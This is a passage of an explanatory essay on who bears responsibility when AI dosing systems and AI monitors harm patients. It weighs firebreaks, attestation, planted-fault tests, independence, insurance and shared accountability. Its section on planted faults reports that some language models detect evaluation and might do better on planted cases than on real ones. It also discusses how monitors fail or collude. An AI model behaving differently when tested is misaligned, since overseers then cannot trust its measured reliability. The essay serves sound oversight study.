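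The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for things like insurance. This immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash, because a car that needs somebody to watch the road and intervene does not count as self-driving under the Act.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. The insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim without waiting for disputes over liability to be settled, and can then claim the money back from whoever was liable, such as a manufacturer. The British government plans to bring the full system under the 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

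### Guidance without legal force

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan, then a law student, calls it the first government framework aimed specifically at AI agents. The framework is voluntary. If the invented hospital were in Singapore and had ignored it, the family could cite the framework as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done, but showing that the hospital had not followed it would not be enough to win.

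Srinivasan reports that the US standards agency NIST also announced an initiative in February 2026 that treats the identity and authentication of AI agents as a research priority. This research could eventually help investigators connect an agent's action to the company behind it, but the initiative does not require companies to identify their agents.

### Proving which system caused the harm

Some harms fall outside these laws. Only individuals can claim under the Product Liability Directive, so it would not have helped a company like Hugging Face. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the hypothetical hospital had installed such a monitor itself, the family would have had no claim against the volunteers who wrote it.

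Criminal law has a different gap, because many crimes require intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that hires people online to do small jobs that together amount to a crime. The workers may not know what they are part of, the user may have asked only for something legal, and the agent cannot have criminal intent, so possibly nobody is guilty. Nobody intended the overdose either, so prosecutors would have to consider offences based on negligence or recklessness instead.

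The largest gap is in proving which of two systems caused the harm. In the original version of the invented case, good logs would be enough to show this. But suppose the dosing system passes a child's details to another company's program, which calculates the dose using the wrong weight. No log shows whether the dosing system sent the wrong weight or the program misread the right one.

If both explanations are equally likely, the family may lose against both companies, even though one of them must have made the mistake. In an American civil case, the family normally has to show that a particular defendant more probably than not caused the harm, and a 50 per cent probability is not enough. Under the EU directive, a court could presume a defect or a causal link if the family shows it is likely, but it is unclear whether a 50 per cent probability would be enough.

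American courts recognise an exception from *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that he had not caused the injury. The family could ask a court to apply the same exception, but both hunters had been careless, whereas one of the two software companies may have done nothing wrong.

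Srinivasan considers missing records the central problem when agents from different companies work together, because without records a court has no evidence for dividing the fault. She adds that established doctrines assume people chose the arrangement. A manufacturer normally selects another company's part before building it into a product, while an AI agent may select another company's agent in the middle of a task. Vicarious liability is also hard to apply, because it is unclear who authorised an agent that no person selected.

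This second problem would arise if the dosing system could choose on its own among several outside programs for calculating children's doses. The hospital might then not know whose program had calculated the dose. The problem does not affect the original pair, because the invented hospital chose both systems.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which company loses this defence when several companies' systems interact, but its wording seems to cover all of them. The more serious difficulty is that each company can still argue that another company's system caused the harm.

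Better records would not solve every case. In the earlier example of three monitors that vote on each dose, perfect logs would only help each company prove that its vote was not needed. Many legal systems make an exception to the but-for test when there were more causes than the harm required. A court would have to decide whether that exception covers a monitor whose vote was not needed.

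## What arrangements would close the gaps?

Courts divide responsibility after a harm, using whatever records and contracts they find. Engineers, economists and lawyers have proposed arrangements that would assign more of that responsibility in advance. Most would help the family in the hypothetical case with only one problem, such as getting compensation or finding out what the hospital knew.

### Liability firebreaks

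*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes "liability firebreaks" for chains in which AI agents pass tasks to one another. In a long chain, the person who set the task cannot reasonably audit the fourth or fifth agent. Contracts would therefore define points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. The paper proposes stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade, than for drafting an email.

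Suppose the invented hospital's dosing system passes a child's details to another company's program, and nobody can establish afterwards which of the two got the weight wrong. As the law stands, the family may lose against both companies. With a firebreak at the handover, the dosing company would have agreed to compensate the family whichever program was at fault, and it would have to recover any money from the other company itself. Another firebreak belongs just before the infusion pump starts, because staff cannot correct a dose once it is in the child's vein.

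An agent's acceptance of liability is worth nothing unless somebody can pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no assets of its own and can create further agents without any record of whose authority they act under. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility, which works if the family can find the owner and the owner has money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes three ways of putting money behind an agent:

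- A sponsor, meaning the person or firm that created or operates the agent, is fully liable for it.
- An insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from whoever was liable.
- The agent posts a deposit in cryptocurrency, which has to be larger if its record is poor.

It recommends starting with sponsors and gradually moving to insurance and deposits. For the hypothetical hospital, deposits look like a poor substitute for sponsors. If an overdose costs 100,000 dollars and happens once in 20,000 doses, the average cost is 5 dollars a dose. Even a deposit of 5,000 dollars, a thousand times that average, would not cover one overdose. The dosing company is a better guarantor because it has signed a contract and a court can find it.

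The option to stop and ask is easier to abuse. A company that wants to avoid liability can design its system to ask whenever the risk is high, and every approval then shifts responsibility to the person who gave it. If forty patients on the invented ward each receive five doses a day, a firebreak at every dose would send the nurse 200 requests a day, and she would soon approve them without looking. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this kind of alarm fatigue and of moral crumple zones. They want systems to let routine work proceed and to require a human's attention when uncertainty or the stakes are high.

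That would cut the number of requests, but it depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty. The hypothetical dosing system might have assigned high confidence to the tenfold dose. The contract should therefore set some stopping points by a simple rule, such as any dose above a fixed maximum, and require those requests to go to a pharmacist who can redo the calculation.

### Signed attestation

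A firebreak determines who pays, but it does not show whether anyone checked the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose attestation to show this. If agent A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C, A usually has no contract with C and cannot watch it. B therefore checks C's work and sends A a cryptographically signed report on it. A has to check both B's own work and whether B checked C's work properly.

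In the invented hospital, the dosing system would sign a statement that it had checked the result from the children's program, perhaps against a table of maximum doses. If the dose proved wrong, investigators would know which company had vouched for it. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, would also grade agents on whom they hire. In its example, one agent hires a broker, the broker hires a carrier, and the carrier exceeds the agreed limit. Each agent's permanent record would show its own performance, whom it hired, and on what terms. A dosing company that picked an untested children's program would damage its own record.

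*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) makes the delegating agent liable for its delegate's violations. It also rates a whole chain by its weakest member, so an unqualified agent can't benefit from a highly certified agent's rating. That rating can still be too generous because errors add up along the chain. If ten programs each get 1 task in 100 wrong and their errors are independent, the chain gets nearly 1 in 10 wrong. Two programs can also fail as a pair even when each works as specified.

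Attestation creates a conflict of interest too, because B gets paid if C's work passes. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B put down a deposit, which it can lose if A disputes the result within a fixed period. If an error comes to light later, only B's reputation suffers. An overdose in the hypothetical hospital might damage a patient's kidneys without anyone noticing for weeks, and by then the company would have its deposit back.

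Above all, A can rely on B's report only if B is good at checking. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. But a certificate is weak evidence once B's designer has updated the model, and somebody has to check that the certifier does its job.

### Why more monitors lead to a regress

If the hospital in the example does not trust its monitor, buying a second one to check the first may reduce overdoses. But the hospital would have the same doubts about the second monitor, and about a third bought to check the second. It cannot learn how reliable the last monitor is just by adding more.

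The problem is worse if the monitors are people or firms with their own interests. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) models a chain in which the first monitor investigates a possible crime, the second investigates the first one's accusation, and so on. Investigating costs money and sometimes misses evidence. Monitors can invent accusations, and a monitor who catches the previous one lying can take a bribe to keep quiet.

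If the chain has a last member, he can lie without risk. The monitor before him then has no honest check to fear, and the same reasoning continues back to the start. If the chain has no end, the rewards have to keep growing:

1. A liar might escape punishment, so the fine for a false accusation must be larger than the reward for accusing.
2. A liar who is caught would pay up to the amount of the fine as a bribe, so the next monitor's reward for reporting him must be at least as large as the fine.

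If the first monitor's reward is 100 dollars and liars face punishment 80 per cent of the time, the fine must be at least 125 dollars, and so must the next monitor's reward. At that rate, the eleventh monitor's reward would be more than nine times the first one's. Since nobody can pay unlimited rewards, Strulovici concludes that purely self-interested monitors who can collude with their neighbours will never investigate honestly, and that institutions therefore need some people who behave ethically.

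Companies that sell software can do each other favours. For example, a firm that certifies monitors might overlook a flaw in a product if its maker sends the firm a lot of business.

Another suggestion is to publish the monitor's code. Caleb Watney, a technology policy researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *Experts*, says that if AI Guardians were open to inspection, "everyone watches the watcher". This would work well for a monitor that is a table of maximum doses, but if the monitor is a learned model, outsiders could read every line and still not know which errors it misses.

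### Planted faults

The economist David Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, offers a way to check a monitor without adding another one. In an earlier working paper version, he imagines a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count to know which answer will earn his wage.

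Organisations already test their security staff with staged threats. American airport security staff see images of bombs that their employer has superimposed on their screens, and government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the border to test the guards.

Rahman works out the payments for a similar case. If checking costs the monitor 1 dollar in effort and the employer plants a fault with probability *p*, then

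payment for correctly reporting a fault = 1 / *p*

payment for correctly reporting no fault = 1 / (1 − *p*)

If the employer plants a fault on 1 night in 20, the monitor receives 20 dollars for correctly reporting a fault and about 1.05 dollars for correctly reporting that there is none. A monitor who always gives the same answer earns an average of 1 dollar a night, whichever answer he picks. One who checks earns an average of 2 dollars, but the effort is equivalent to losing 1 dollar, so a slightly higher payment makes checking worthwhile. If the employer plants a fault only once in 1,000 nights, the payment for finding it has to be 1,000 dollars. Rahman acknowledges that real employers cannot always pay such sums, which limits how rare the planted faults can be.

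Rahman also answers the regress. If a monitor departs from his instructions but his reports remain just as accurate whatever the workers do, no test could reveal the departure. Nobody needs to correct it, because his reports still expose the workers' misconduct. Only departures that change the reports matter, and planted faults can reveal those.

In the hypothetical hospital, pharmacists could insert tenfold overdoses for invented patients among the real proposals, with no pump connected to deliver them. Of twenty planted overdoses, the monitor should miss about one if it normally misses 1 error in 20, and about ten if it shares the dosing system's weakness and misses half. The hospital could tell the difference within days, far sooner than by checking ordinary doses by hand. The hospital should also plant unusual but correct doses, because a monitor that blocked every dose would catch every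 overdose.

A manager who has seen the monitor miss ten times out of twenty cannot later claim that she had no reason to doubt it. If she kept using it without a good reason, the overdose traces back to that decision. If a manager never ran the test, she has to explain why, since it takes so little effort.

The monitor is not paid and has no desire to slack off, but the company that makes it is tempted to save effort when deciding how much to spend on testing and retraining. The hospital should therefore tie the company's fee to the monitor's results on both planted overdoses and planted correct doses.

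Planted faults test the monitor only on errors that somebody thought to plant. If pharmacists make up errors like those of human prescribers, they may repeat the mistake that the monitor company made in its own tests. They should instead copy errors that this dosing system has made, for example in trials. The tests will still miss any weakness that the pharmacists share with both systems.

The test also has to stay secret. Rahman admits that his scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor what to expect, and Strulovici adds that it is vulnerable to corruption between the employer and the worker. A hospital manager and the dosing company might agree to plant only easy errors so that the arrangement looks safe. Some language models can also detect when they are being evaluated, according to research that Tomašev and colleagues cite. A monitor built on such a model might do better on planted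 doses than on real ones, even if no engineer intended it. The planted records should look exactly like real ones, and a regulator or insurer would be a safer choice to plant them than a hospital that would prefer not to know about the monitor's failures.

### Independence between the two makers

A regulator could require the makers of a controlled system and its monitor to be independent. Separate ownership would be the easiest requirement to enforce, but the studies of shared errors suggest it would achieve little if both companies build on similar models. Tomašev and colleagues list dependence on a few underlying models, which they call "cognitive monoculture", among the threats to whole networks of agents. A better rule would require the two systems to differ in their training data, underlying model and, where possible, method, for example by pairing a learned dosing system with a monitor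 that follows fixed rules.

A monitor's independence can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose the invented hospital has to choose between two monitors. The first misses 1 error in 20 on its maker's tests but half of this dosing system's errors, while the second misses 1 error in 5 of every kind. With the first monitor, 50 doses in 100,000 do harm, compared with 20 with the second. A hospital that compared only the makers' test results would choose the first monitor, which is more dangerous. The second may raise more false alarms, though, and a very inaccurate monitor would be a poor choice however independent it was.

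Money can also compromise independence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports an experiment in India, where factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected polluted less. By analogy, a hospital should not buy its monitor through the dosing company, because the monitor's maker would not want to lose that company's recommendation.

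If strict separation keeps the two companies' engineers from talking to each other, they will not discover that one system fills in a missing weight and the other treats that value as real. The companies should therefore keep their data and models separate but exchange specifications and test the connection together. Independence makes a shared failure less likely, but it does not determine who is responsible if one still occurs.

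### One answerable party

Before using the two systems, the hypothetical hospital could name one person or firm to answer for both. The British law on self-driving cars and the American rule for brokers already name such a party in their fields. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act for customers on online platforms, suggests choosing the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. By that principle, the monitor company would answer for the detector, and the hospital would answer for the threshold and the decision to combine the two products. Naming only one of them would assign responsibility less precisely, but the family would not have to deal with the two blaming each other.

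The hospital probably needs to name both a firm that can pay and a person who can understand the arrangement and switch it off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation has to designate people to oversee AI, train them and give them defined tasks. They also need the understanding to see when to act and the control to do so. The paper distinguishes people who correct single outputs as they appear, people who watch a system's performance over time, and people who enforce rules and contracts. The hypothetical nurse could do only the first job. The hospital should name someone like the head of medication safety, who sees the results of the planted faults and can compare them from month to month.

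Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke objected to a similar proposal on the grounds that naming a person may just create a scapegoat. Gaube and colleagues also warn of arrangements that make people responsible for harm they can't prevent. The danger is smaller if the person answers for her own decisions and not for every overdose. She should have to explain why she kept the monitor running after its measured miss rate doubled, but not why it missed one error she could not have known about.

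She also has to be able to use her authority to stop the system in practice. If pharmacists have forgotten how to work out doses, or the hospital has laid off most of them, she cannot switch off the dosing system without endangering forty patients. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that machines could do, so that they keep their skills. The invented hospital could run the ward by hand one night a month, which would also show whether anybody objects when she uses her authority.

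### Strict liability, insurance and funds

Legislators could make the operator strictly liable, so that the hypothetical hospital would have to pay for any overdose the two systems caused, however careful the hospital had been. It could then try to recover the money from the two companies. This would close the gap left by the EU's product liability rules, which normally exempt a hospital that only uses the products.

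It would also give the hospital a reason to look for shared weaknesses. At 100,000 dollars per overdose, the hospital would pay about 500,000 dollars for every 100,000 doses if its two systems were independent, and about 5 million if they shared a weakness. Under a negligence rule, it might pay nothing in either case if the family could not prove carelessness, and a test that revealed the weakness would only give the family evidence.

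The rule could backfire if it covered machines but not people. Suppose doctors who prescribe by hand harm 20 patients in 100,000, and the families can prove negligence in 4 of those cases. The two systems would harm only 5, but the hospital would have to pay for all 5, so it would save money by keeping the more dangerous method. Legislators could avoid this by applying the same rule to people and machines. New Zealand's public accident scheme comes close to this. It compensates patients for many injuries caused by treatment, regardless of fault, and largely bars them from suing for damages.

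Strict liability does not help a patient if the liable party is bankrupt, so some proposals add compulsory insurance. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond before being certified. Before administrative costs, a fair premium for the invented hospital would be 5 dollars a dose if the two systems were independent and 50 dollars if they shared a weakness. An insurer that charged 5 dollars when the fair premium was 50 would soon lose a lot of money, so it would have good reason to require tests with planted faults before signing.

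Insurance works best when losses are unrelated, as with house fires in different towns. If hundreds of hospitals use products based on the same model, one faulty update could injure patients in all of them in the same week, and the claims might bankrupt the insurer. A public fund could cover losses of that size. It could also pay if nobody can establish which system failed or if the responsible company no longer exists.

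A fund pays the family quickly, but without a lawsuit they may never learn what happened. And if every company contributes the same amount, none gains anything by making its products safer. Legislators could reduce both problems by linking contributions to measured miss rates and by requiring an investigation before the fund closes a case.

### Shared accountability

The last proposal is to hold a defined group jointly accountable. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest it as a way out of their impossibility theorem. In the earlier example with two highly autonomous machines, 0.4 of the responsibility belonged to no one. If groups could bear responsibility as well as individuals, that 0.4 could belong to the nurse, the dosing system and the monitor together. Tibebu and Shemtaga leave how to calculate a group's share to a later paper.

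A useful coalition would consist of the hospital and the two companies. Assigning 0.4 to a nurse and two programs would make the sum correct but give the family no one to approach. Before the systems went into service, the hospital and the companies could sign an agreement to test them together, share their logs after an accident and give injured patients a single contact. They would pay the family first and divide the bill afterwards by a formula chosen in advance, since each company will favour the formula that suits it once it knows the facts.

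Thompson's problem of many hands also applies to coalitions, since three organisations that share responsibility may each leave the work to the others. Their agreement can counter this by assigning each task to one member and making every member liable for the full damages. The members might also agree on terms that suit themselves, such as easy tests, so a regulator should approve the agreement on behalf of the patients, who don't take part in negotiating it.

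Coalitions are possible only where the members know one another. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under a single organisation, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The hypothetical hospital and its suppliers could put themselves in the second category by signing an agreement. If the dosing system could choose any children's program on the internet, nobody could list the members beforehand. The hospital would then have to restrict the choice to companies that had signed the agreement, or require the dosing company to take responsibility for whichever program its system chose.

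### What each proposal closes

The table compares the proposals on the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe and on compensation. It assumes that each proposal works as intended in the hypothetical hospital.

No proposal fully closes the culpability gap. If everyone took proper care and a patient still suffered harm, an arrangement that always produced a culprit would mean blaming an innocent person. An insurer, a fund or a company that accepted liability in advance can compensate the family whether or not anybody deserves blame. The family may still want an explanation, which most of the proposals that secure compensation don't provide.

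| Proposal | Culpability | Moral accountability (explaining to those affected) | Public accountability | Active responsibility (preventing harm) | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability firebreaks | No | No | No | Partly | Yes, if a solvent firm stands behind the agent |
| Signed attestation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Planted faults | Partly, by removing the excuse of ignorance | Partly | Yes, if the hospital publishes the results | Yes, for known kinds of error | No |
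| Independent makers | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| One answerable party | Partly, if the person has real authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the party is a solvent firm |
| Strict liability with insurance | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Compensation fund | No | Only if it must investigate | Only if it must investigate | Only if contributions depend on safety | Yes |
| Shared accountability | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, if at least one member can pay |
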